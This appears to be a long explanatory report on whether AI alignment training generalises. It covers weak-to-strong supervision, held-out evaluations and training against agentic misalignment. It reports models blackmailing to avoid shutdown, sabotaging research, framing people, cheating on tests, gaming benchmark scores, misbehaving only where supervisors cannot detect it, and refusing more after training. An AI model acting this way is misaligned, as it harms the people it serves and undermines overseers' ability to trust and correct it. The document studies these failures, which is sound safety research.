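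The researchers used two tasks. In the first, people estimated which of two quantities was larger without looking anything up, for example whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kg. They had 15 seconds to give a probability, 60 more to revise it, and then another 180. In the second, they judged whether claims by American politicians and journalists were true. They could search the web, and the three periods were 30, 90 and 360 seconds. The two tasks produced about 26,500 judgements, and a third of those on the estimation task were slow.

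To imitate a situation where slow judgements are scarce, the researchers hid most of them from the learning algorithms. In the harshest version, they left slow judgements for only 3% of person-question pairs. On the estimation questions, one of the best methods had a mean squared error of 0.098 with all the slow training judgements and 0.114 in the harshest version. Always predicting 50% gives 0.138, so the method kept about 60% of its advantage over this baseline. On the political claims, even the best method had only a small advantage, scoring 0.123 compared with 0.137 for always predicting 50%.

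They also tested a system that was given the correct answers and predicted with complete confidence that everyone would give them. On the estimation questions it scored 0.216, far worse than predicting 50%. People are often unsure or wrong, so a system rewarded for predicting their answers has to learn something other than the truth.

This relies less on transfer than Taylor's case, where there are no slow judgements to learn from. Here, some slow judgements were always available in training, and the same people and questions could appear in both the training and test data. A model could therefore be trained on one person's slow judgement of a question and tested on predicting another person's.

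Evans and colleagues concluded that the dataset had failed, for three reasons:

- Slow judgements were more accurate than fast ones, but not by as much as they had hoped.
- They couldn't distinguish differences between people from noise. The best two-thirds of the participants might all have been equally good.
- Each task had fewer than 2,500 questions, which was too few for the models to learn from a question's wording how people would answer it.

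The last problem would probably be less serious today, because language models learn a lot about questions from other text before anyone fine-tunes them. The first is still easy to run into. If fast and slow judgements agree on 95% of questions, a model can score 95% by copying the fast ones, which doesn't test transfer. Developers should measure how much the two kinds of judgement differ before training. Evans and colleagues recommended tasks that need more research and where each bit of extra work improves the answer slightly.

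### Weak supervisors and strong students

Another approach avoids paying people for hours of thought by putting a weak model in the human's place. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, did this at OpenAI with models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which used about ten million times as much pretraining computation as the smallest. They went through three steps for each task:

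1. Fine-tune a small model on correct labels, and have it label some new examples.
2. Fine-tune a large model, the student, on the small model's labels, mistakes included.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct labels, to see how well it can do the task. Its score is the ceiling.

The researchers then calculated the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

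If the supervisor gets 60% right, the student 72% and the ceiling model 80%, the PGR is (72 − 60)/(80 − 60) = 0.6. A student that only matches its supervisor scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. Weak-to-strong generalisation means a PGR above 0.

Two students with a PGR of 0.6 can be quite different. If the ceiling is 20 percentage points above the supervisor, a student with that PGR may have corrected 12 of the supervisor's mistakes on 100 questions, or it may have corrected 20 and made eight new ones. PGR is also sensitive to noise when the gap between supervisor and ceiling is small. With a supervisor at 78% and a ceiling of 80%, one percentage point of noise in the student's score changes the PGR by 0.5.

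Burns and colleagues tried 22 language classification datasets, a set of chess puzzles, and the data OpenAI used to train reward models for ChatGPT.

| Task | PGR with ordinary fine-tuning | Change that helped most |
|---|---|---|
| Language classification | Above 0.2 even with very weak supervisors, and often above 0.5 for the largest students | Rewarding confidence: from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8 for the widest gap |
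| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the weakest supervisors, and sometimes above 0.4 when the gap was small | Having the supervisor teach a medium-sized model, which then teaches a larger one |
| Reward modelling | Usually about 0.1, and almost never above 0.2 | First training on the conversations without their ratings: a gain of 0.1 to 0.2 |

Rewarding confidence works by mixing the supervisor's label with the student's own prediction. Suppose the supervisor gives an answer a 30% chance of being correct and the student gives it 90%. The method rounds the student's prediction up to 100% and, with equal weights, trains the student towards the average, 65%. Because this target is still above 50%, the student can keep favoring its answer even though the supervisor disagrees. This is useful if the student is right, but it also reinforces the student's mistakes.

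Reward modelling had the worst results, which is a problem for alignment because current schemes rely on reward models to judge difficult outputs. A reward model that recovers a tenth of the gap has learned little beyond what its supervisor could teach it directly.

**Copying the supervisor.** The students learned some of their supervisors' mistakes. When the gap between student and supervisor was large, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the training data. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have raised the PGR by about 0.15, but identifying that moment requires the correct answers. With unlimited data, a student that fits the labels perfectly has a PGR of zero. The same problem arose with the honest and instrumental policies, where more labels eventually favoured the policy that predicts the evaluator.

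More encouragingly, larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes than smaller students did. But this might not carry over to people supervising a superhuman system, and Burns and colleagues give two reasons why their set-up may be too easy.

First, the students hadn't been pretrained to imitate small language models, so the supervisors' mistakes may have been hard for them to learn. Future models will have been pretrained on an enormous amount of human writing and will probably be very good at predicting our mistakes.

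The second reason is that the students' pretraining data probably covered many of these tasks. The internet has plenty of simple science questions with good answers, for example, so a weak supervisor only has to show the student which of its existing abilities to use. No such answers exist for questions beyond human ability, so a superhuman model's knowledge of them might be harder to bring out. In a small check, Burns and colleagues had AlexNet, an old image classifier, supervise a vision model that had never seen a label in pretraining. The student still did much better than AlexNet, so seeing answers in pretraining can't be the whole explanation.

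### Mistakes where the supervisor is ignorant

An average over all the questions doesn't show where the student goes wrong. The worst case for an alignment scheme is a student that behaves well wherever its supervisor could catch it and badly elsewhere. *Super(ficial)-Alignment* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) tests for this.

In the experiments, weak models taught strong ones to prefer harmless responses, while a second goal pulled the students the other way. In one version, the second goal was to be helpful, which sometimes means doing what a harmless model would refuse to do. In the other, training pushed the student further towards harm whenever it already leaned that way. The "deception score" is the share of new mistakes, meaning test cases the student got right without the second goal and wrong with it, that the strong model knows about and the weak one doesn't. A model counts as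 knowing about a case if, when trained on correct labels, it puts at least 75% probability on the right response. If the second goal causes 200 new mistakes and 60 of them are of this kind, the score is 0.3.

The scores in the reward modelling experiments were all around 0.2 or higher, and some exceeded 0.5. They got worse as the gap between student and supervisor grew. Using only the labels that the supervisor got right with high confidence didn't help. Putting a medium-sized model between the supervisor and the student helped somewhat.

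"Deception" seems too strong a word. If a third of the cases are ones that only the student can get right, mistakes that fall at random would already give a score of about a third. Yang and colleagues partly dealt with this by showing, for one supervisor, that the score grew faster than the share of such cases. But another possible explanation is that the supervisor's labels give the student only weak guidance on cases the supervisor can't get right, so the second goal can easily change the student's answers. This would also explain why using only confident labels didn't help, since the student then got even less guidance about the other cases. Yang and colleagues found a similar pattern without a second goal, but said that bad labels could have caused it.

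Still, a retailer whose assistant misbehaves only where nobody can tell won't care much whether the assistant meant to deceive anyone. The experiment gives a reason to expect such mistakes when a model has several goals, as every commercial assistant does. It also suggests that researchers should report the student's accuracy on the cases its supervisor got wrong or didn't know, along with the PGR.

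**Later attempts to recover more of the gap.** Lang, Huang and Li (2026), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, train the student to recognise questions that it can answer by itself. It then learns from its own answers to those, and from the supervisor's labels for the rest, after adjusting these labels to agree better with those of similar questions. These are some of their PGR figures, with GPT-2 supervising a model with 14 billion parameters:

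| Method | Science questions (SciQ) | Yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) | Everyday reasoning (CosmosQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.46 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Rewarding confidence | 0.61 | −0.11 | 0.27 |
| Selective labels | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.35 |

The selective method did best on all three, but it recovered only 15% of the gap on BoolQ, where rewarding confidence made the student worse than its supervisor. The method also needs other questions with correct answers to teach the student what it knows, so the method relies on this self-knowledge transferring to the new questions. Lang and colleagues report that it transfers across tasks and difficulty levels, which is promising, but they tested only questions with known answers.

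The largest improvement came from having AI agents do the research. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues built agents that proposed methods, ran experiments and tried again. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reports that two human researchers reached a PGR of 0.23 after working on four existing methods for seven days. The agents reached 0.97 after another five days, at a cost of about $18,000. The supervisor had half a billion parameters and the student had four billion.

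The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the results then disappeared in production, so they don't show that the problem is nearly solved. A long search for the methods that score best on a test can find ones that work on that test and little else.

### From easy problems to hard ones

In the weak-to-strong experiments, the supervisor labels every kind of question and gets some of them wrong. People supervising an AI system might instead be reliable on easy questions and unable to judge hard ones at all. Burns and colleagues call the corresponding problem easy-to-hard generalisation, and it is closer to Christiano's worry about logical sentences. To test it, researchers can sort questions with known answers by difficulty, train a model only on the easy ones, and compare its score on the hard ones with that of a model trained on hard ones.

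*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) found that models trained on easy questions often did surprisingly well on hard ones, about as well as models trained on hard questions. The questions ranged from primary-school science to university-level subjects, and the paper used several measures of difficulty, including school grade. Easy data could even be the better choice, because hard questions cost more to label and their labels contain more mistakes.

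Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, applied the idea to judging answers. They trained reward models on easier mathematics problems and used them to score solutions to harder ones, which improved the final answers. This is encouraging for schemes that need a model to judge work people can't, although the steps of a hard mathematical solution may look much like those of an easy one.

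More recent results are less encouraging. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) rated the difficulty of questions in six datasets by how well thousands of language models had answered them, without considering what people find difficult. Generalisation between difficulty levels was often limited, and neither easy nor hard training data consistently improved performance across the whole range.

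These findings may be compatible, since the studies measured difficulty differently. To a language model, a university chemistry question might be just another fact it has read, so university questions may not be much harder for it than school ones. For most alignment schemes, the important boundary is where people can no longer check the answer, which favours human measures of difficulty. But if developers also need the model to work at the limit of its own ability, they should test it on questions that are hard for the model.

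New cases can differ from training cases in ways other than difficulty. In *Generalization Analogies*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) built 69 shifts between training and test data, in eight categories, to test whether a reward model that learns to prefer responses that follow instructions in one setting still prefers them in another. They put the 15 hardest shifts into a testbed called GENIES.

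By default, the reward models often didn't learn to favour responses that followed the instructions, and tended instead to favour responses that resembled ordinary internet text. The two preferences are hard to separate in typical training data, because a response that follows the instructions usually also sounds like something a sensible person would write. They differ when, for example, a user asks for a deliberately bad cover letter to use in a class. A reward model that has learned to favour following instructions should score the bad letter higher, while one that has learned to favour sensible writing should score a good letter higher.

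Methods that used the reward models' internal representations generalised better than ordinary fine-tuning, but they also often failed to distinguish following instructions from behaviour that accompanies it. GENIES seems a better template for testing a proposal than a single difficulty scale, because it covers many shifts, including some where rules that agree in training give different answers.

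### Designing a held-out evaluation

A held-out evaluation is one that developers use neither for training nor for choosing a training method. People tend to forget the second condition. If developers try 150 methods that all do nothing, and each score has random noise with a standard deviation of three points, the best method will appear to improve the model by about eight points. Burns and colleagues checked their methods against the correct answers many times during development, but they held out their largest model and about half of the language tasks.

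Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, give the clearest rules for choosing such a test. They had AI agents look for training methods that reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. For each one the agents could improve their scores on three to five benchmarks, and never saw another benchmark that the researchers kept back. The held-out benchmark had to involve the same mechanism as the others but come from a different distribution. It could differ in three ways:

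| What changes | What the agents worked on | Held-out test |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | Seeking power in text adventure games, among other tests | The same kind of choices in different games |
| Domain | Making claims that a given source doesn't support | Checking whether summaries agree with their sources |
| Format | Obeying instructions hidden in text that the model processes | The same attack on a model that is using software tools |

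When researchers test whether a fix for deception generalises, the mechanism behind the lying should be the same in training and testing. A model may lie because it is under pressure or because somebody has told it to. Training that stops the first kind of lie may not stop the second, so a test of the second wouldn't show whether the fix for the first had generalised. Keeping the mechanism the same is sensible for someone developing a method, but someone deciding whether to use the model needs to know about both kinds of lie and should ask for a separate held-out test of each.

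For all ten failures, the agents' best method beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark. When agents had just one benchmark to improve, the result didn't generalise. This is a good reason to use several at once, and to combine the scores so that a method can't score well overall without improving on every benchmark. Chen and colleagues used the geometric mean. If a method closes half of the gap to a perfect score on two benchmarks and none of it on a third, the ordinary average is 0.33, but the geometric mean is zero.

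They also used the held-out scores to choose which leading methods to test further, so those scores were no longer completely independent evidence about the chosen methods. They then used Petri, a tool in which an AI auditor invents new situations and talks to the model for up to five turns. This test was cleaner because no method was chosen by its Petri score. The chosen methods did better than the untrained model on almost every failure and conversation length. But the same AI model acted as both auditor and judge, so this result depends on what that model classifies as bad behaviour.

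Tests should also measure side effects, because a method that makes a model less deceptive may still not be worth using if it also makes the model worse at following instructions. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, but with their sample sizes they could have missed a drop of less than about 11 points. Scores for following instructions fell for all ten of the reported methods, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them.

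Putting this together, a developer could proceed as follows:

1. Write down the mechanism of the failure, and what result would show that the training method doesn't work.
2. Choose a test where this mechanism operates in a new scenario, domain or format. Changing the format is usually the most demanding, because a model can learn to behave well in one kind of conversation.
3. Have someone outside the project keep the test, since training on the evaluation's own scenarios would make it useless.
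4. Run it once, on the final method. If the result leads to changes, find another test for the next version.

The fourth step is expensive, and people will be tempted to skip it. Chen and colleagues caught their agents also taking shortcuts, cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those, the agent had resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance.

### Asking a model what it would do

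Many safety tests consist of describing a situation to a model and asking what it would do, or which action is right. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that the answers are weak evidence of how an agent built on the same model acts. An agent here is a language model inside software, called a scaffold, that feeds it information and carries out its commands.

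To infer an agent's behaviour from a questionnaire, we need two assumptions. One is that the model's answers match what it does in a real situation with a scaffold around it. The other is that its behaviour in some situations carries over to the rest. Both are assumptions about transfer, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young concentrate on the first because it gets less attention. They describe four differences between a model that answers a questionnaire and an agent:

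- **Inputs.** In their example, a questionnaire tells the model that its developer will replace it tomorrow and asks whether it would secretly copy itself. An agent in that position would see messages about lunch, a fire safety policy, an email that mentions a new version, and a list of files. Nobody would point out that it had a decision to make.
- **Outputs.** The questionnaire usually offers a few options. The agent can put together thousands of small actions, each of which may look harmless.
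- **Interaction.** The agent sees the results of what it does and adapts, often over a long period.
- **Internal processing.** A scaffold may give the agent a memory and prompt it to make plans, neither of which the questionnaire involves.

The retailer's assistant will almost certainly say no if asked whether it should use a colleague's password without permission. In the actual job, the password is one line in a long file and nobody has mentioned permission, so the assistant must first notice the problem that the question made explicit.

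In one of their examples, a model with tools scored 27.3% on a set of questions about time, while a similar model without tools scored 3.9%. This shows that agents can do more, but not that they are more willing to do harm. They also cite much more relevant studies, in which models that usually refused harmful requests in a chat often carried them out as agents, even without a jailbreak. In another study, ordinary training on human feedback made a misaligned model behave well in chat tests but not in agentic tasks.

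Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young accept that this evidence is preliminary, and questionnaires can still be useful. If a model says that it would use the password, the developer has found a problem with little effort. But if the model says that it wouldn't, the retailer needs more evidence. The developer should also put the assistant on a test computer, with the password in a file and a fault that using the password would fix, and then check the log. Since customers may run the model in scaffolds that the developer has never seen, the test is worth repeating in several different ones.

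The same criticism applies to some held-out evaluations. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young count MACHIAVELLI, the set of text adventure games that Chen and colleagues used to study power-seeking, as a questionnaire. A model that passes on new games has transferred its behaviour from some described choices to other described choices. The test for hidden instructions is closer to what an agent does because the model uses tools.

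### What a proxy test can't settle

All these tests rely on the gap in the test resembling the real one, which nobody can check without labels for the real cases. In the experiments by Burns and colleagues, larger students recovered more of the performance gap on language tasks and less of it on chess puzzles. Whether transfer improves or worsens as models grow may therefore depend on whether supervising a superhuman system is more like the language tasks or the chess puzzles.

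It helps a bit to test a method on increasingly wide gaps between the training and test questions, because a method that works across all of them deserves more trust than one that has worked only across the narrowest. But someone has to know the right answers at every step, so developers can't test beyond the questions whose answers people can establish. A model might use a different rule on questions just past that limit.

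Passing these tests also doesn't rule out rare failures. If a model makes no mistakes in 300 independent tests, its error rate on such tests could still be as high as 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. This limit applies outside testing only if the model behaves the same there, which may be false for models that can recognise tests.

Failing such a test is often more informative than passing it. The weak-to-strong experiments were probably easier than the real problem, in the two ways that Burns and colleagues describe, yet ordinary fine-tuning recovered only about a tenth of the performance gap on reward modelling. A developer who proposes to use that method on questions beyond human judgement should have to explain why it would do better there. The developer could answer that the next model will be more capable, since results on the language tasks improved with model size, but Burns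 and colleagues found no such improvement on reward modelling.

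## Training a model so that its judgements carry over

The retailer's assistant has to follow its own password advice when it is at work. Developers have run experiments on very similar cases, and in 2026 several reported training methods that make good behaviour in one setting more likely to carry over to another. Most of these developers tested the methods on their own models, and some other results are much less favourable.

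### The gap that chat training left

This research started with a set of tests that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published in 2025. Each test puts a model to work in an invented company, gives it a goal, and lets it discover that it could protect or advance this goal by acting unethically. The first experiments used Claude Sonnet 3.6 operating a simulated computer, and Anthropic released the code so that others could repeat them.

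In one blackmail test, the model's goal is to serve American interests and its job is to answer a company's email. From the email it learns that an employee called Kyle is about to wipe it, and that Kyle is having an affair. It can threaten to expose him, or keep answering email and accept being wiped. In other tests, the model can sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime. Anthropic calls this kind of behaviour agentic misalignment.

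Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail up to 96% of the time in tests that researchers designed to make the bad option tempting. The figure is therefore not an estimate of how often the model would blackmail anyone in ordinary use. But the model had been through a lot of safety training, which most people would have expected to cover blackmail.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a longer account of the same work, considers three explanations for this behaviour. The safety training might have accidentally rewarded it. Training for other skills might have produced it as a side effect. Or the safety training might not have reached situations like these, so the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining.

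They favour the third. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of chat conversations in which the model had no tools. When they ran a scaled-down version of that training on a smaller model, the rate of misaligned actions fell slightly and then levelled off. They also found that Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research less often when the AI in the scenario was named Claude than when it had another name. This fits the idea that the model treats an unfamiliar prompt as the opening of a story and continues it the way science fiction usually does, unless something in the prompt connects it to the character it learned in safety training.

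They also point out that alignment improved during later reinforcement learning, when it should have worsened or stayed the same if that training were the cause. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the reinforcement learning in their experiment used only exercises meant to teach harmlessness. It can't rule out training for other skills as the cause.

### Training on scenarios like the test

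The obvious remedy is to train on the kind of situation where the model failed. Kutasov and colleagues had Claude generate tens of thousands of scenarios in which an AI system has a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. They then fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts (about 30 million tokens) in which the model had rejected the unethical option. The average rate of misaligned actions across the three kinds of test fell from 22% to 15%.

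That is a small improvement, given that every transcript showed the right decision in almost the same situation.

Changing the responses worked much better. The researchers generated new ones with added instructions to consider the role of AI agents carefully, oppose deception, and leave final decisions to people, then removed these instructions before training. The model made the same decisions in the new transcripts as before, but now tended to explain them, for instance by noting that changing some performance data would amount to falsifying records. Training on these transcripts cut the rate to about 3%, and training on a larger set of about 85 million tokens cut it to about 1%.

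Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons matter more than the actions. They may be right, but their experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the reasons. The added instructions also asked for deference and respect for rules, so the new responses probably differed in both attitude and amount of explanation. A cleaner experiment would compare the better responses with copies that omit only the sentences giving reasons. The "reasons" are also only explanations that the model writes for its reader, because the researchers had switched off its separate thinking step.

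A more serious problem was that training on scenarios similar to the three kinds of test lowered the scores on those tests but did not reduce misalignment in Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, a held-out evaluation that covers a much wider range of bad behaviour. The released model Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows the same pattern. Its training included such scenarios and its blackmail rate was close to zero, but in situations far from that training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which wasn't trained on such scenarios.

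Suppose that a model has 50 kinds of bad behaviour with a common cause, and the developer has a test for one of them. Removing the cause would eliminate all 50 and improve the test result. Training on the test's own scenarios might eliminate only the tested one, yet improve the result just as much. The developer would then be worse off than before the training, because the test would no longer show that something was wrong. The model might also learn to recognise this style of scenario and behave well only there.

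Kutasov and colleagues still consider this kind of training sensible for narrow problems, such as a particular jailbreak, where the test covers nearly everything the developer wants to fix. It also makes sense to train an assistant directly on the few decisions that could do great harm, rather than hope that training on a million polite conversations will cover them. A developer can train on some of these decisions and hold out others for evaluation, but a low score on scenarios that resemble the training data shouldn't count for much.

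For the same reason, Anthropic's headline result, that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test, needs careful interpretation. Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 were the only released models trained on similar scenarios. The test has been public since 2025, though, so later models' training data may have included descriptions of it. Kutasov and colleagues ran most of their experiments on models pretrained before the test was published, so these experiments are better evidence than the perfect scores. Anthropic has since found other harmful behaviour by testing models in a broader range of simulated jobs.

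### Advice to users in difficult situations

The most useful training set they found consists of conversations in which a user has a reasonable goal and could achieve it by breaking a norm or getting round some form of oversight, and the assistant gives advice. None of the conversations involves an AI system in trouble.

In one example, a user who runs cybersecurity for a power grid complains that staff must approve any defensive measure affecting more than 10% of the network. Attackers are exploiting the delay, so the user asks whether to raise the threshold to 20% or 25%. The assistant declines to pick a number. It asks why an automated response once cut off 47,000 customers, and suggests letting software take small, reversible measures immediately while people still approve the drastic ones.

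Three million tokens of such advice did as well on the tests as the 85 million tokens of scenarios written to resemble them:

| Training set for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misaligned actions, average over the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios where the model resists | About 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with better reasoning in the responses | About 30 million | About 3% |
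| A larger set of those | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | About 1% |

(Kutasov and colleagues also describe the last result as a rate of zero, but their other figures imply about 1%.)

The model trained on advice also did better than the models trained on test-like scenarios in the overall "misaligned behavior" category of an older version of the automated assessment. This result matters most for judging a proposal. Advising a user and acting alone are different kinds of behaviour, so a good score in the blackmail test shows that some of what the model learned carried over.

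The advice has to be good, though. Claude produced it by drafting a scenario based on part of Anthropic's constitution (the company's statement of how its models should behave and why), revising the scenario, writing a response, and then rewriting the response with the relevant part of the constitution provided. When the researchers left out the final rewrite, the rate of misaligned actions rose to 19%, whereas leaving out the scenario revision raised it only to 2%, which was within the margin of error.

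The rate without any of this training was 22%, so advice that hadn't been rewritten hardly helped. Covering ethical dilemmas in the data is therefore not enough. Something in the rewritten answers made the difference, but the experiment doesn't show whether it was the explanations, a more careful tone, or better advice.

### Documents, stories and unused tools

Kutasov and colleagues also tried to teach the constitution more directly. They had Claude write documents like those in pretraining data, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts, about an AI that behaves as the constitution describes. They added fictional stories about admirable AI systems, few of which related to blackmail. They trained a base model on all this before teaching it to hold conversations.

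Training on a large set of documents and stories lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. These figures aren't comparable with the ones in the table, because they measure only blackmail and start from a model with much less safety training. The rate was still falling at 350 million tokens, so more documents might lower it further. That amount of text is much larger than the three million tokens of advice, but the two methods can be used together.

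Documents taught models the content of the constitution better than question-and-answer conversations with the same information. Kutasov and colleagues found that models that recalled the constitution better also resorted to blackmail less, which is some reassurance that they hadn't just learned to recite it. But the models gave different answers to "What does Claude think?" and "What do you think?", and this gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5. The training seems to have taught them facts about a character called Claude without making them identify fully with it.

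To see whether the effect lasts, the researchers trained several versions of a smaller model with reinforcement learning. The versions that started out better aligned were still better aligned afterwards. As before, this training rewarded harmlessness, so it pushed in the same direction as the documents. The experiment doesn't show what happens when later training pushes the other way.

The last change took the least effort. The existing reinforcement learning exercises mostly consisted of a harmful request in a chat. The researchers added descriptions of tools and more varied background instructions, but didn't change the request. The tools were never useful for answering it. Even so, the model improved somewhat faster on the blackmail, sabotage and framing tests. Perhaps it had learned to be careful only in prompts that looked like a chat. The researchers changed the tools and instructions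 together, so we can't tell which of them helped.

### The same examples with different explanations

A model's training examples often fit several rules, as with the primes below n = 40. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) showed that documents can affect which rule the model learns.

For example, Li and colleagues trained two copies of a base model, Llama 3.1-8B, each on documents about a different model spec (also called a constitution). Both specs described the same taste in cheese, such as a preference for cream cheese over Brie, but one explained it by a liking for affordable things and the other by a liking for American things. The researchers then fine-tuned both copies on the same conversations about cheese.

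The first copy preferred the cheaper items when asked about art or transport. The second took more pro-American positions on political and cultural questions. The cheese conversations could not have caused this difference, so it must have come from the documents. The conversations still contributed, since copies trained on the documents but not the conversations showed the intended values less strongly.

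The documents play much the same role here as people's judgements of plausibility did in learning the prior, but nobody can directly inspect the plausibilities the model ends up with.

Li and colleagues then tried their method on agentic misalignment. They wrote a spec that explains, among other things, why fear of being shut down can distort a model's judgement. They trained models on documents about the spec, then on ordinary single-turn conversations, and tested them as email agents.

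| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before the training | 68% | 54% |
| Conversations with written-out reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents first, then conversations | 5% | 7% |

With the documents, the models also needed 10 to 60 times fewer conversations to do equally well. But Qwen3-32B reached nearly zero without the documents when it was trained on enough conversations that included written-out reasoning. The documents may therefore matter less to a developer who does a lot of reasoning training, though the test had become too easy to show any remaining difference.

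This spec discusses self-preservation, the subject of the test, so the documents differ from the test in format but not much in subject. The constitution and stories that Kutasov and colleagues used were further from the test.

**Rules or reasons.** Li and colleagues compared three specs with the same five core rules. The first had only the rules, the second also explained the values behind them, and the third split them into many specific rules, making it as long as the second. Both longer specs led to fewer misaligned actions than the short one. The explanations were better than the specific rules at preventing a model from reinterpreting its safety rules to justify doing harm. Qwen2.5-32B did this in 20% of cases with the short spec, 12% with the specific rules and 2% with the explanations.

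Explaining a rule helps, and so does listing cases it covers. A retailer could tell the assistant why passwords are private, or add that this applies to passwords in log files and to those of people who have left. Listing cases works only for those somebody has thought of.

### Rewarding good traits in a few conversations

OpenAI has tried to get similar results from reinforcement learning alone. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) started with 15 traits, such as honesty and openness to correction, and 12 subject areas, such as health and law. A language model combined these into difficult conversations, each with its own criteria for a good response. One conversation is about coming off a medication safely, and another is about a risky firmware update.

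They replaced 5% of an ordinary reinforcement learning mixture with these conversations and compared the resulting model with one that had the same amount of training on the ordinary mixture alone. The new model did better on 44 of 53 other evaluations of alignment and benefit to users, and its average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. After correcting for the number of comparisons, 30 of the improvements and three of the declines were statistically significant.

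Since the conversations covered many subjects, some of the evaluations could have overlapped with them. The researchers therefore trained another model with conversations about health only. It beat the comparison model on 17 of 19 evaluations that had nothing to do with health. Here are four of the scores, where higher is better:

| Evaluation | Ordinary training | 5% health conversations |
|---|---|---|
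| Not cheating on impossible coding tasks | 0.136 | 0.400 |
| Not being deceptive in written-out reasoning | 0.595 | 0.663 |
| Questions about the model's goals and preferences | 0.940 | 0.983 |
| General misalignment | 0.840 | 0.877 |

The first three gains are statistically significant. The last isn't (p = 0.27). If the training had no effect on that measure, a difference at least this large would turn up about 27% of the time. The abstract nevertheless lists reduced "general misalignment" among the improvements, so a reader who saw only the abstract would think that the broadest measure had clearly improved. The other results don't depend on this one.

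The gain in coding is the most impressive, because refusing to fake a solution to a programming problem has little to do with medical advice. But the model presumably still cheated a lot at 0.400.

Jagadeesh and colleagues checked several less interesting explanations:

- **The new conversations themselves.** They trained a model on the same conversations but rewarded it for being generally helpful and following instructions. It did not improve significantly on any of ten representative evaluations, whereas the model with the original rewards improved on seven.
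- **More refusals.** The new model refused more often, in 23.9% of the evaluation responses compared with 13.2%. In everyday chat, refusals went from 1.5% to 2.7%. But where neither model refused, the new one was still better on 19 of 20 evaluations.
- **Recognising tests.** On the 16 evaluations that used data from real users, it did better on 14, with an average gain of 3.6 points. The average on the other 37 works out at about 11.5. So the improvement isn't confined to artificial prompts, but it is much smaller on real ones.

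They also found that the new model was harder to push into bad behaviour. Instructions to act as a careless medical adviser lowered its score on health questions by 0.12, compared with 0.25 for the ordinary model. A similar result for harmful fine-tuning is harder to interpret, because that test compared the new model with one that hadn't been through reinforcement learning.

### Attempts to repeat the results

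Everyone who reported these successes had an interest in the method working. Anthropic and OpenAI tested their own models, often with their own tests and graders. Li and colleagues used models from other companies, but they worked in Anthropic's fellowship programme, and Kutasov was one of their advisers. This is normal in the field, since outsiders can't retrain Claude or GPT, but it makes attempts by other groups more valuable.

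In the closest thing to a replication, Google DeepMind's interpretability team adapted both Anthropic methods to Gemini 3 Flash. Training on single-turn advice improved behaviour on all four safety tests, including the email scenarios and five-turn conversations with a persistent auditor. Training on documents improved it on most of them. The team reports the direction of these results but not exact rates.

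They also describe what went wrong. They spent weeks without getting any benefit from the documents, and the model often lost other abilities. Early versions could name the right values when asked but didn't act on them reliably in conversation. In another attempt, they trained the model to ask for clarification when a request was vague. Each example was reasonable, but there were so many that the model began asking for clarification of "What is 1+1?". And because the new examples contained no tool use, some models became worse at using tools, which can look like a principled refusal in a safety test. For example, a model might not send a blackmail email only because it can no longer send email.

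*Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026), a smaller project, reports that behaviour in Qwen models with about four billion parameters generalised better when training included the reason for it. One of the three behaviours tested was resisting shutdown, so including reasons may help bad behaviour generalise as well as good.

OpenAI got weaker results from training on documents. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice et al., 2026) had found that training on stories and articles about well-behaved AI systems improved small models' answers to multiple-choice questions about AI behaviour. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) trained a model similar to o4-mini on about 340 million tokens of the same data, then on mathematics, coding and reasoning. The model did better on questions like those the documents were based on. But whether the documents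 showed AI systems behaving well or badly made no difference on most chat tests, or on average in tests of agents.

This doesn't directly contradict the other results. The documents described AI systems in general, not the model's own principles, and the researchers deliberately left out any safety training afterwards. Li and colleagues also found that documents alone did much less than documents followed by examples. But the experiment shows that hundreds of millions of tokens about good AI behaviour aren't enough.

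The hardest test comes from Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*. They trained gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, using documents, example conversations and reinforcement learning based on a constitution. Then they rewarded it for breaking the constitution's rules.

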